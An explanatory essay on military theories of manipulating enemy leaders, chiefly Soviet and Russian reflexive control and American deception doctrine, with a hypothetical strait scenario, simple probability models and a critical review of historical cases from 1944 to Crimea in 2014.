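# Military Doctrines for Manipulating Enemy Decision-Makers, and Their Use in the Age of AI

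## What does it mean to manipulate an enemy's decision-makers?

Manipulating an enemy's decision-makers means shaping what the leaders of a hostile state or army see and believe, so that they themselves choose to do something that serves the manipulator. The practice is ancient, but written theories of it are fairly recent. Soviet and then Russian military authors developed a theory called reflexive control. Authors in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, write about cognitive domain operations, and the United States has manuals on deceiving enemy commanders and influencing foreign audiences. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects all of these because it can fabricate evidence cheaply and because armed forces have begun using it to process evidence before it reaches commanders.

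### A decision as a chain

Intelligence agencies collect information, analysts interpret it, staff turn the interpretation into options, the leader picks one, and subordinates carry it out. An opponent can interfere at any of these steps.

Suppose two countries, Arvenia and Belmar, face each other across a strait. Belmar plans to land troops in the south. Arvenia's defence minister has one squadron of warships and must decide where to station it, and Belmar wants it in the north. So Belmar moors dummy landing craft in its northern harbours, where Arvenia's satellites will photograph them. A double agent tells Arvenia's analysts that the craft are for a northern landing, which fits what they already think because Belmar landed there in the last war. While the minister's staff are drafting options, Belmar proposes talks on the southern fishing grounds, so that sending warships south would look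 like a provocation. Belmar also triggers false air-raid alarms through the night, which leave the minister tired and hurried when she has to choose. If she still orders the squadron south, a forged order cancelling hers may hold it in port for a day.

Military writers divide this chain into different stages. Much American writing follows the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described a fighter as repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) describe what an attacker attempts at each stage: to saturate or fake what the target observes, bias its interpretation with fear or loyalty, make it hesitant or overconfident in its choice, and provoke it to act too early or not at all. They also distinguish acute effects, which appear within minutes or days, from chronic ones, which build up over weeks or years and change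 what the target finds credible. Belmar did not have to create its chronic effect, which came from the memory of the last war.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the manual for American deception planners, poses three questions about whether the target sees the staged event, whether the target concludes that it is real, and what the target then does. A deception succeeds only if the target acts, or fails to act, in a way that helps the commander who planned it. Planners must therefore trace every path by which information reaches the target, from the sensor through each office, because the people along it condense, combine and slant what they pass on. An Arvenian officer who condenses forty pages to one may cut the detail that Belmar planted.

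A deceiver can try to make the enemy doubtful, by presenting so many plausible dangers that he freezes or scatters his forces, or try to make him certain of something false. The manual's example of both at once is Operation Bodyguard, which protected the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies created doubt by threatening invasions through Norway and the Balkans, and they convinced the German command that any landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais.

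The scheme can fail at any link. The Federation of American Scientists (2006), summarising an earlier edition of the manual, noted that the target may never receive the story, may disbelieve it, may be unable to act on it, may hesitate, may do something nobody foresaw, or may discover the deception. If a false story had to pass five links, with an independent 80 per cent chance at each, it would get through about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real links are not independent, and a planner can improve the odds by sending the story by several paths. Still, a scheme that needs one particular decision from one particular person is at a disadvantage compared with one that aims to spread general confusion.

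### Leaders, publics and open threats

So far Belmar has targeted a handful of people, but it could target Arvenia's voters instead. Suppose rumours spread through the northern ports that the government plans to abandon them, and crowds gather. The minister knows that the landing will come in the south, but keeps the squadron in the north because the cabinet would otherwise fall. The ships end up in the same place, even though nobody in the ministry believes anything false.

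Small Wars Journal's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025), a literature review, found that Western analysts mostly studied the manipulation of whole societies through social media, while Chinese military authors were also interested in key decision-makers. This imbalance probably arises because swaying a public requires wide reach and leaves traces that outsiders can count, whereas deceiving a minister requires knowledge of particular people and the channels they trust, and usually secrecy.

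Coercion is different because it changes the consequences of a decision-maker's choice and leaves her picture of the situation alone. If Belmar announces that it will shell the southern ports unless the squadron stays north, the minister understands what Belmar wants and why. Philosophers also typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power and warns that it is difficult to separate from the other forms. A bluff, for example, can combine coercion with deception. If Belmar threatens to fire missiles that are actually plywood, it both frightens and fools the minister who gives way.

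### A crowded vocabulary

The terms for manipulation and influence are not settled. In *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, Wanless and Pamment (2019) reviewed the terms used in industry, government and the media and found no common set. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) wrote that meetings on disinformation had in common an "often exasperating semantic debate."

Disinformation usually means false information spread on purpose. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a witness from the Global Disinformation Index, a group that studies the problem, objected that this definition would include talk of Santa Claus. The witness preferred to look for intentionally misleading narratives, whether their individual claims were true or false. The objection also applies to war, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise deception planners to use far more true indications than false ones. A search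 for false statements alone would therefore miss most of a good deception.

Military deception is the narrowest of the terms. In American doctrine it covers actions that deliberately mislead an adversary's military, paramilitary or extremist decision-makers so that they do, or don't do, something specific that helps the mission. Psychological operations are broader and need not involve falsehood. The Pentagon dropped that name in 2010, and the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored it. The memorandum defines psychological operations as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences, including governments, groups and individuals, to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and ultimately behaviour.

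Perception management covers both. Wikipedia's *Perception management* gives a Pentagon definition that repeats much of this wording and adds intelligence systems and "leaders at all levels" to the targets. It combines truth, secrecy, deception and psychological operations. An influence operation is a coordinated and often covert effort to change what a foreign audience believes or does, whether or not the military runs it. Governments, firms and campaigners also try to influence people legitimately, so to judge whether an operation is malign, Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, in *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign*, look at features such as the quality of the content and what the operation asks its audience to do.

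These categories overlap a lot. Belmar's dummy boats are both military deception and perception management. Its rumours in the ports are an influence operation whoever spreads them, a psychological operation if the army does, and disinformation if they are lies.

Cognitive warfare, the newest and most disputed label, broadly covers contests over an adversary's perception and decision-making. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report by the alliance's chief scientist, presents it as wider than psychological operations, partly because the attacker need not choose a specific audience or know what change in behaviour will follow. On this account, sowing chaos is enough. Rushing and colleagues define it as a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making and would judge success by the quality and speed of the target's decisions, so chaos would count only if it led someone to decide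 worse.

Some proponents of cognitive warfare claim that the practice is new, not just the term. *Cognitive Warfare and the Changing Character of Engagement* (Giordano, 2026) argues that psychological operations change what people believe, whereas cognitive warfare changes how they think, through overload, fear and similar pressures. The distinction is of doubtful use. Belmar's dummy boats change the minister's beliefs and its false alarms wear down her reasoning, but commanders were exhausting their opponents long before anyone used the word "cognitive", and Giordano offers no measured case in which one effect occurs without the other.

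Žilinčík (2026), in *Cognitive warfare*, argues that propaganda by itself cannot be warfare, because war requires violence on both sides. He also argues that the literature confuses means, effects and places when it treats the mind as weapon, target and battlefield together. He would call the activity attempted subversion, and would study the specific emotions, such as fear or hatred, that a campaign exploits. The Small Wars Journal review considered the term "subversion" but rejected it, because China and Russia also intend to attack commanders' judgement in wartime, which the term does not cover.

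Both seem to be right about different things. Žilinčík objects to the mainstream use of the term, for the digital disruption of societies, and explicitly leaves aside work on the performance of commands. His objection therefore applies to the rumours in Arvenia's ports but hardly to the dummy boats.

The US government has not settled on a definition of cognitive warfare either. Congress required the Pentagon to define the term by 31 March 2026, but the deadline passed without a public definition. Robert Green was still asking for one that September in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026).

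### Terms from computing and from the study of crises

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. As a result, it can answer questions, summarise reports and write in almost any style or language. ChatGPT and Claude run on these models.

A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something. Most discussion of deepfakes is about those that target voters, but a forged call from a superior officer would target a single decision.

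A decision-support system is software that gathers, summarises or ranks information and options for a commander or leader. Some systems use language models, while older ones rely on databases and fixed rules. Both kinds come between the incoming information and the person deciding, and do part of the work that analysts and staff officers once did alone.

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. It falls when waiting looks dangerous, for instance when each government believes a surprise attack could destroy its missiles on the ground.

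Escalation is inadvertent when it results from an act whose effect on the other side nobody intended or foresaw. For example, a navy hunting submarines to protect its convoys might sink one that carries nuclear missiles, and the opponent might mistake this for the start of an attack on its whole nuclear force.

### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about manipulation rest on doctrinal writing, procurement records, observed operations and experiments, and these are worth different amounts for different questions.

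Doctrinal writing includes manuals, textbooks and articles in military journals. Neither manuals nor journal articles show that a method works, but an official manual does show what a state tells its forces to do. A journal article is much weaker evidence of that, because its author may be giving only a personal view and may be arguing for a bigger budget.

Procurement records, such as tenders, contracts and budgets, show that someone in a government wanted something enough to pay for it. They don't show whether the supplier delivered, whether the product works, or whether doctrine influenced the purchase. Software that monitors foreign social media, for example, could be useful to either a psychological warfare unit or an embassy's press office.

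Observed operations show what states have actually done, but it is hard to tell from them whether a deception changed the enemy's decision. An outsider can find the dummy boats and see where the squadron went, but not why it went there. Arvenia's minister may have favoured the north all along, in which case Belmar's scheme would look successful but have changed nothing. Finding out usually requires the deceived side's archives, which open decades later if at all. The record is also skewed because it omits deceptions that nobody discovered.

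View and share counts do little to fill the gap because, as Rushing and colleagues point out, they measure exposure and don't directly measure effects on decisions. In their worked example, set in an invented country called Norland, an analyst has time-stamped command logs and after-action notes, and can check whether decisions came later or went wrong more often under attack. Researchers rarely get such records from a real crisis.

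In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of manipulated information by showing it to one randomly chosen group, withholding it from another and comparing their choices. But experiments sacrifice some realism, because the participants are seldom heads of government, have no country at stake, and may lack the advisers and time a leader would use to check a suspicious report. Tests on software are less affected by this problem because the model in the laboratory can be the same one a ministry runs, although the tests usually leave out the people who would check its answers.

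## How is reflexive control supposed to work?

Reflexive control is a Soviet and Russian theory of how to get an opponent to freely make the decision you want by passing him selected information. The Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre founded it in the 1960s, and military officers later turned it into checklists for commanders. Readers without Russian know it mainly through two American researchers. Diane Chotikul interviewed Soviet émigrés in the 1980s, and Timothy Thomas has since summarised dozens of Russian military articles.

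### Lefebvre's answer to game theory

In the early 1960s Lefebvre worked at the First Computer Center of the Soviet Ministry of Defense, which was looking for ways to optimise decisions. According to *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986), his colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Under their "principle of guaranteed results", a commander should pick the plan with the best worst case, so that his success does not depend on what the enemy decides.

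In 1963 Lefebvre proposed a system with one unit to simulate your own decisions, another to simulate the enemy's, and a third to choose. When critics invoked the principle of guaranteed results, he replied that you could influence the enemy's decision. An enemy commander decides based on information about the battlefield, his own troops and yours. If you can alter that information, you can lead him to choose a plan that looks optimal to him but is optimal for you.

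A year later Lefebvre devised a notation for this. In simplified form, *S* is the situation, *Sy* is the defender's picture of it, and *Syx* is the attacker's picture of the defender's picture. The attacker decides what picture he wants the defender to have and tries to get the defender to adopt it, which Lefebvre would write as *Syx* → *Sy*. The letters *x* and *y* are added to the symbols for goals, doctrines and decisions in the same way. Longer strings describe more devious schemes. For example, *Syxy* is the defender's idea of what the attacker thinks the defender sees. The notation records who believes what about whom, but a commander still has to guess what a defender will conclude from a given message.

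Chotikul also reports that a KGB officer named Panov wrote a classified report on this work in 1968 and that, according to Lefebvre, the subject became secret soon afterwards. She took this as a sign that the Soviet leadership valued the theory highly. But Lefebvre was not a neutral witness, since he had emigrated in 1974 and, by her account, was anxious for Americans to take the theory seriously. Soviet officers also kept publishing about it. V. V. Druzhinin, a colonel-general on the General Staff, and D. S. Kontorov discussed it in a 1976 book on military systems engineering. Vasara (2020), in *Theory of Reflexive Control*, drew on publicly available Russian and Western documents, partly to lessen the "aura of secrecy" around the subject.

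### Four periods

*Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) divides the theory's development into four periods: research (early 1960s to late 1970s), practical (late 1970s to early 1990s), "psychological-pedagogical" (early to mid-1990s), and "psycho-social" (from the late 1990s).

The labels are loose, but the Dutch officer Kamphuis reports in *Reflexive control* that the Soviet military formally adopted the concept in the late 1970s, which fits the end of the research period. *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought* (Yüksel, 2023) dates serious military interest only from the early 1990s, which is too late given the 1976 book.

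In the 1990s, officers became able to use the term "reflexive control". When Major General M. D. Ionov began writing on the subject in the 1970s, no Soviet military encyclopaedia listed the term, so he wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. Thomas and later Western authors take their lists of methods from articles by Ionov, Colonel S. Leonenko, Colonel S. A. Komov and the naval captain F. Chausov, all published between 1994 and 1999. Much of what Western readers know as a Soviet theory therefore comes from Russian journals of the decade after the Soviet collapse.

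### Two definitions

In 1967, Lefebvre defined reflexive control as the process in which one party transfers to another "the grounds for decision-making" (quoted in Klarić and Mandić, *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*). He counted provocation, lying and deception among its results.

The best-known English definition of reflexive control is usually credited to Thomas. It describes giving a partner or opponent "specially prepared information" so that he will "voluntarily" make the decision the initiator has chosen for him. But Chotikul quoted almost the same words in 1986 from a study Lefebvre published in 1984, so the definition is essentially Lefebvre's. It is much stricter than his 1967 definition, which any successful feint would satisfy. The 1984 wording requires the manipulator to have a particular decision in mind and the target to reach it unforced.

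The officers tended to relax these conditions again. Leonenko wrote in 1995 that the goal was to prompt the enemy to make a decision unfavourable to himself. That is easier than inducing one particular decision, since a commander usually has many bad options and only one that matches your plan.

### The filter and its weak link

Leonenko explained that an enemy commander bases decisions on his idea of the situation. Intelligence informs this idea, but a stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience shapes it. The commander uses this set, called the filter, to separate useful information from useless and true from false. The main task of reflexive control is to find the weak link in the filter and exploit it.

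Suppose a general distrusts agents because they have lied to him before, and trusts intercepted radio traffic because it has not misled him. This filter is sensible and usually serves him well, but an opponent who knows about it will ignore the agents and stage a radio conversation for him to intercept. Similarly, Arvenia's minister in the previous section was vulnerable because her staff remembered that Belmar had landed in the north in the last war.

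Finding such a link takes a great deal of knowledge about the enemy. Druzhinin and Kontorov wanted a planner to know the enemy's politics, ideology, doctrine, objectives, forces and organisation, as well as the personal qualities, relationships and emotional state of the people in charge. Ionov distinguished traits that anyone may have, such as fear of danger or an uncompromising, confrontational attitude, from those that come with a role, such as leading or obeying. He also warned that a coalition is a far more complex target than a single state because its members differ in thinking, aims and politics.

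A filter may include machines too. In *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations*, Jaitner and Kantola explain that the Russian idea of "information resources" covers technology as well as people. Leonenko expected computers to expose some schemes and be deceived by others.

### The degree of reflex

In reflexive control, "reflex" means the manipulator's ability to imitate the opponent's reasoning, not a knee-jerk reaction. The degree of reflex measures how many layers deep the imitation goes. In Leonenko's scheme, as Thomas presents it, side A is at degree zero if it acts without considering what side B will do. A is at degree one if it models B but assumes that B is not thinking about A. A is at degree two if it takes into account that B is at degree one, and so on.

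Suppose a defender has to guard one of two mountain passes. His army always camps at the eastern pass, which also has the better road. At degree zero he stays there out of habit. At degree one he asks which road an attacker who ignored him would take, and stays in the east because the road there is better. At degree two he reasons that the attacker knows where the army camps and will come through the west, so he moves west.

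A side does best when it reasons exactly one level above its opponent, which requires knowing the opponent's level. Thomas writes that the side with the highest degree of reflex has the best chance of winning, but this fails in the example of the passes. If the attacker never considered the defender and took the better road, the degree-two defender is at the wrong pass, while a defender who had not thought at all would have stopped the attack. Chotikul warns against underestimating an enemy's degree of reflex, but overestimating it can be just as harmful.

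The idea also appears in Western work. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory (2026)* places later Russian work on "reflexive games" by Novikov and Chkhartishvili beside Western "level-k" models, in which each player thinks one step further than they assume the others do. Lefebvre tended to apply the idea to whole nations. He told Chotikul that American society was at degree zero and Soviet society at degree one and rising. She reports no measurement behind this claim, and it is hard to see what could be measured, since a society does not try to predict an enemy's move as a commander does.

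### Ionov's four groups of methods

Ionov sorted the ways of controlling an enemy into four groups, which Thomas describes as a checklist for commanders at all levels.

Power pressure includes shows of force, ultimatums, threats of sanctions, raised alert levels, weapons tests and limited strikes. It also includes showing mercy to an enemy's ally that has stopped fighting, and seeming dangerous to deal with, for instance by giving authority to an irresponsible person. In another article, Ionov gave deliberate cruelty to civilians or prisoners as an example of harsh pressure.

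Commanders can give the enemy false information about the situation by displaying weakness where they are strong, building mock installations where they are weak, bluffing about weapons and deliberately losing critical documents. They may also leave an encircled enemy a way out so that he retreats along it.

Other methods influence the enemy's decision algorithm, the routine he uses to turn information into orders. These include repeating the same exercise until he expects it, publishing a distorted doctrine, and striking his command posts and key people.

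Finally, you can change how much time the enemy has to decide. You can leave him little time by starting combat unexpectedly, or feed him information about an earlier, similar conflict so that he hastily settles on a familiar answer.

Only part of reflexive control is deception. Ionov's checklist also includes coercion and destruction. An enemy who gives in to an ultimatum may understand the situation perfectly, and blowing up a command post involves no persuasion. It is also hard to say that an enemy who yields to a limited strike has decided "voluntarily".

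### Komov's eleven techniques

Komov, a prolific writer on information warfare, renamed reflexive control the "intellectual" methods of information warfare and listed its elements in 1997. Thomas's version of the list has twelve entries, with "overload" appearing twice, once for conflicting information and once for too many messages. Kamphuis lists it once, which leaves eleven. These elements fall roughly into four groups.

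| Family | Technique | What the manipulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirecting forces | Distraction | Threatens a vital place, such as a flank, while the enemy is preparing, so that he reconsiders his plan |
| | Deception | Makes him move forces to a region that seems threatened |
| | Exhaustion | Draws him into useless operations before the real fighting |
| | Provocation | Pushes him into an action that helps you |
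| Clogging judgement | Overload | Sends him too many messages, or conflicting ones |
| | Paralysis | Makes him fear for a vital interest or weak spot |
| Changing the sense of danger | Pacification | Passes off preparations for an attack as routine training |
| | Deterrence | Creates an appearance of insurmountable superiority |
| Dividing and discrediting | Division | Convinces him that he must act against his coalition's interests |
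| | Suggestion | Offers information that affects him legally, morally or ideologically |
| | Pressure | Discredits the government in the eyes of its people |

Belmar's dummy landing craft were deception in Komov's narrow sense, because they were meant to draw the Arvenian squadron north. Belmar might overload Arvenia's judgement by broadcasting orders for six different landings in one night. It could lower Arvenia's sense of danger by holding a landing exercise every spring for three years, then land for real in the fourth. It could divide Arvenia from an ally by leaking a genuine record of the ally offering to trade away Arvenian fishing rights.

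Chotikul describes two types of reflexive control, which help to sort this list. The constructive type leads the enemy to choose something favourable to you, while the destructive type paralyses or neutralises his decision-making. Deception and provocation are constructive, while overload and paralysis are destructive. The destructive methods do not meet Lefebvre's 1984 definition, because they leave the enemy unable to choose well without determining what he chooses. Suggestion and pressure often don't meet it either, because damaging a government's reputation at home need not lead it to any particular decision.

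### Reid's ten kinds of interaction

While the officers listed things to do, the American analyst Clifford Reid asked what each trick changes in the opponent's mind. In a 1987 book chapter, which Thomas summarises, he used only Soviet sources to describe ten kinds of reflexive interaction.

One kind of reflexive control gives the opponent a false or incomplete picture of the situation. Three others give the opponent a false idea of how the manipulator sees the situation, what he is aiming at, or what doctrine he follows. A basketball player's feint is the standard example of a false aim.

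In three more, the manipulator tries to shape the opponent's goal. He may create it directly, by posing a threat that any rational enemy must respond to, or indirectly, for instance by feigning weakness so that the enemy decides to attack. Or he may misrepresent his own view of the situation to the opponent and let the opponent deduce a goal from it.

The last three depend on who is involved. A third party may steer a conflict between two others. A manipulator may exploit an opponent who is himself attempting reflexive control, since that opponent is imitating the manipulator's thinking and will react to whatever he is shown of it. The manipulator may also control an opponent whose doctrine is based on game theory. A commander who always takes the plan with the best worst case is predictable to anyone who knows how he rates the outcomes, unless he chooses at random. In effect, this makes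 the critics' "guaranteed results" of 1963 a weakness.

Thomas describes the seven kinds that don't depend on a special opponent or a third party as essentially principles of deception. Lefebvre's own list, which Chotikul gives, also has ten entries and includes supplying the opponent with a doctrine or even a finished decision.

### Chausov's principles and his measure of risk

Chausov's 1999 work included five planning principles. Planners should have a definite goal and a complete picture of the measures needed to reach it. They should know the intellectual potential of the commanders and staff officers concerned. Goals, missions, place, time and methods should fit together. Planners should also forecast the condition a side will be in when the measures take effect, and they should anticipate events. The forecast matters because information takes time to travel, so a story designed for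 a confident enemy may reach him after a defeat.

Chausov also proposed a number for the risk, the difference between guaranteed and situational effectiveness:

R = Eg − Es

Guaranteed effectiveness (Eg) is the lowest result a plan can produce, whatever the enemy does. Situational effectiveness (Es) is the result the commander expects from his chosen action, given how he judges the situation. For any single plan, Eg minus Es is zero or negative, because Eg is the minimum. The size of the gap is how much of the expected result depends on the enemy behaving as predicted.

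A hypothetical commander has two plans of attack. The cautious plan has at least a 40 per cent chance of success whatever the enemy does, and a 70 per cent chance if the enemy falls for a feint (R = 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3). The bold plan has a 10 per cent chance at worst and an 80 per cent chance if the feint works (R = 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7). If the feint works with probability p, and the worst case follows when it fails, the cautious plan succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.3p and the bold plan with probability 0.1 + 0.7p. These are equal at p = 0.75, so the bold plan is better only if the commander is more than 75 per cent sure that the feint will work.

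That is a lot of confidence, given that the five-link deception in the previous section worked only about one time in three. At those odds, the bold plan succeeds about 33 per cent of the time and the cautious one about 50 per cent. Lefebvre's critics may have been too rigid in insisting on guaranteed results, but Chausov's measure shows what a commander gives up by ignoring them.

### North or south: how deception spends trust

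None of these lists covers how often a commander can use the same trick. For example, an attacker might have to choose between a northern and a southern axis while the defender watches his preparations. The preparations point to the true axis unless the attacker is faking, which he does with probability d. The defender initially thinks north and south are equally likely.

Now he sees preparations in the north. Either the attack really is northern and the preparations are honest, which has probability ½(1 − d), or it is southern and they are fake, which has probability ½d. His confidence in what he sees is therefore

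½(1 − d) ÷ [½(1 − d) + ½d] = 1 − d

| How often the attacker fakes (d) | Defender's confidence in what he sees | Defender's best response | How often the attack surprises him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Believe it | 1 time in 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Guess | Half the time |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Prepare for the opposite | 1 time in 10 |

An attacker who fakes one time in ten can expect the defender to believe the fake, because the other nine sets of preparations were genuine. If he fakes half the time, the defender learns nothing from his preparations. The defender is then often wrong, but the attacker no longer controls where the defender goes, so this is Chotikul's destructive type of control. If the attacker fakes nine times in ten, the defender prepares for the opposite of what the preparations suggest, and learns as much from them as he would from genuine ones.

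Deception relies on trust, but each fake the defender discovers raises their estimate of d and makes the next one less likely to work. This is a good reason to save fakes for important occasions, and it explains why the theory also makes use of truth. SOFREP, a military news site, quotes Lefebvre as saying in 1984 that to predetermine an adversary's decision "sometimes it is necessary to send him true information". Chotikul and Thomas both stress varying one's techniques, since the enemy learns to recognise a repeated trick.

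The example assumes that the defender knows d. In war he has to estimate it from a few past cases, and an attacker with an undeserved reputation for honesty can do well for a while. Chotikul reports that Soviet experiments found that reflexive control works without feedback. That may hold for a single attempt on a trusting target, but over repeated attempts, an attacker without feedback doesn't know whether the defender will believe the next fake or infer the opposite.

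The defender's filter may also make him favour one direction from the start. Suppose he thinks a northern attack 80 per cent likely because the last attack came there, and puts d at 0.3. Northern preparations raise his confidence in a northern attack to about 90 per cent (0.56 ÷ 0.62). If he sees southern preparations instead, he will think a southern attack only about 37 per cent likely (0.14 ÷ 0.38), even if the preparations are genuine, so an attacker heading south hardly needs to fake anything.

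### Is it more than ordinary deception?

Kamphuis regards reflexive control as a refinement of *maskirovka*, a broad Russian term for military deception that includes camouflage, feints and secrecy. Thomas compares reflexive control with American perception management and says that the Russian theory aims to control an opponent more than to manage him. But the difference between "control" and "manage" is little guide to what staff officers do, and Thomas (2019) himself calls reflexive control "a method of deception" in *Foreword Introduction Conclusion*.

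Reflexive control begins with a model of how a particular opponent reasons, including what he thinks you think, whereas camouflage can work on an observer you know nothing about. Reflexive control can also use true information and open threats. Martínez Pontijas (2020) argues in *Reflexive Control* that it is much more than disinformation, starting from the premise that an adversary will always use the information available to him when he decides.

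Reflexive control is closer to American deception doctrine than it first appears, because the American doctrine also aims to make a particular decision-maker act in a certain way and relies mostly on true indications. The practical techniques of reflexive control are mostly old, and the most distinctive part of the theory is its explicit layers of beliefs about beliefs and the notation for them.

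The label is also applied broadly. Some Russians use it for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Thomas (2019), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory*, applies it to an email that tricked supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny into loading malware, a use broad enough to cover nearly every confidence trick.

### Its standing in Russian doctrine

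The idea appears in official Russian writing, but official texts that endorse the theory by name are much harder to find. No Soviet military handbook mentioned reflexive control in the theory's early years. A 2011 Russian defence ministry document on the armed forces' activities in "information space" defines information war as including "forcing a State to make decisions in the interests of their opponents". Thomas sees no difference between this and the theorists' definitions. But "forcing" also covers sanctions and bombing, so the document shows that the ministry shares the theorists' aim but is much weaker evidence that it has adopted their method.

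A 2018 three-volume dictionary of terms from the journal *Military Thought* defines reflexive control and the "information packet", a prepared message that may transmit a sense of risk, a motive or a stereotype. Its definitions date from 2011 to 2014. The dictionary records how officers use these terms but does not instruct them to use the method.

Keir Giles, a researcher at the NATO Defence College, has said that the phrase "reflexive control" is no longer current in Russia and that "perception management" has partly replaced it. Kamphuis sides with Thomas against him because the Russian concept is older than Western thinking on information operations. But a concept's age is weak evidence of whether people still use its name, and the dictionary and an article that Chausov published in 2017 are better evidence.

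Two other officers, V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin, recommended in 2015 that the armed forces create a special unit, with its own staff and equipment, to study opponents and advise commanders on reflexive control. The recommendation suggests that no such unit existed then, or at least none they could discuss publicly.

Ionov listed distorted doctrine among his methods of reflexive control, and Major General A. F. Klimenko wrote in 1997 that Russia's military doctrine itself has the property of reflexive control over the other side. This is not unusual, since every state that publishes a doctrine hopes to influence foreign readers, but it means that a published doctrine is weak evidence of what a state privately plans. Russian military journal articles are somewhat better evidence of what officers think, because the officers disagree with one another in them.

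Yüksel studied the 1990 to 2010 issues of *Military Thought*, found no consensus on reflexive control in the Russian high command, and calls it an essentially contested concept. Officers he labels modernists saw it as part of winning information superiority. Traditionalists, mostly senior officers, wanted to confine it to psychological operations and doubted that information could replace weapons. One critic, V. I. Orlyansky, admired the theory's development but wrote in 2008 that the influence of information on individuals or populations was "rather low", and that it was probably too early to insist that methods of manipulating people's consciousness were "really available".

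## Has reflexive control been shown to work?

The evidence offered for reflexive control is usually a story in which an opponent received a message and then did something foolish. To show that the method caused the decision, one has to establish which decision the manipulator wanted, what information he planted to bring it about, that the information reached the decision-maker, and that the decision-maker would otherwise have decided differently. The last is usually the hardest to prove.

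Simple deceptions can meet all four conditions. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslav forces set up fake targets in Kosovo, and Thomas reports that NATO fired at them. A decoy is obviously meant to draw fire, and no pilot would knowingly bomb one.

Operation Bagration, the Soviet offensive of summer 1944, is a less clear case. The Red Army hid its build-up in Belarus and left large armoured forces in Ukraine, and the German command kept much of its mobile reserve in the south. But Ralf Wadenstrom, who sees in Bagration the logic that reflexive control later formalised, writes that the Soviets reinforced what the Germans already believed, so the reserves might have stayed in the south anyway. Bagration also took place about twenty years before Lefebvre's work, so it shows at most that deception can work. Evidence for the theory would have to come from cases in which modelling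 the opponent's reasoning changed the outcome.

### The faked radio talk of 1993

In the autumn of 1993, members of the Russian parliament who were defying President Boris Yeltsin occupied their building, the Moscow White House. According to Thomas, the police let protesters overrun one of their communications posts on the day of a huge demonstration. The authorities then broadcast, on a normally idle frequency, what sounded like two senior interior ministry officers planning to storm the building. One kept saying "get the Chechen", meaning Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of the parliament, and told the other to kill him if necessary. Within minutes Khasbulatov and the former vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, came out onto the balcony and told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station. This gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

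Thomas introduces the story with "reputedly" but concludes that the operation "had indeed worked". His only source is an interior ministry lieutenant who talked to him in Moscow in 1994. The lieutenant had some reason to make his ministry look clever, and Thomas does not say whether he took part in the operation. The claim that the leaders heard the broadcast is inferred from the timing. They might have sent the crowd to Ostankino anyway, since a television station is an obvious target for an uprising.

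It also isn't clear what the planners wanted. Thomas says they aimed to get the occupiers out of the building, but it was the call to seize the station that helped Yeltsin. Thomas also writes that the military acted against Yeltsin's explicit orders, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to give him a pretext. A recording of the broadcast, or testimony from Khasbulatov or Rutskoi that they had heard it, would make the account much stronger.

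### Dummy missiles on Red Square

The Soviet Union paraded fake intercontinental missiles through Moscow during the Cold War. King (2017), in *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars*, identifies one as the GR-1, shown in 1965, a year after Moscow had abandoned the project. Thomas explains the scheme as reflexive control. The Soviets knew that foreign attachés reported on the parades in detail, so they gave the dummies huge nose cones and planted further false evidence for any intelligence service that looked into them. The aim was to make Soviet forces seem stronger than they were and to lure Western scientists into copying technology that led nowhere.

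The dummies certainly existed and the attachés saw them. Thomas's source for the plan behind them is a 1999 article in the newspaper *Moskovskii Komsomolets*. He names no Western laboratory that wasted time on a false lead. King takes the plan from a later book by Thomas, and Euromaidan Press relies on Thomas when it compares the parades to Russian threats over arms for Ukraine, so neither adds new evidence.

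It is also doubtful that the deception would have helped Moscow even if it had worked. An American government that overestimated Soviet warheads might have become more cautious, or might have built more missiles.

### Crimea, 2014

In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Putin denied that they were Russian, then admitted it in April. Meanwhile Russia held large exercises near Ukraine's border. The Ukrainian garrisons mostly did not fight, and no Western state intervened.

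In the case of Crimea, there is evidence from the target's side, because in 2016 Kyiv published the transcript of its security council's meeting of 28 February 2014. The acting defence minister told the council that Ukraine could muster about 5,000 combat-ready troops. Members feared that resistance would give Moscow an excuse for a full invasion, and they rejected martial law. So the council did know about the Russian deployments, and they influenced its deliberations.

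Russia's denials had little to do with Ukraine's decision to hold back, since the council knew whose soldiers it was discussing. Its members were worried that Russia had an army on the border and Ukraine barely had one, which was mostly true. This is what Ionov calls power pressure, but a government formed only the day before might have held back even without it.

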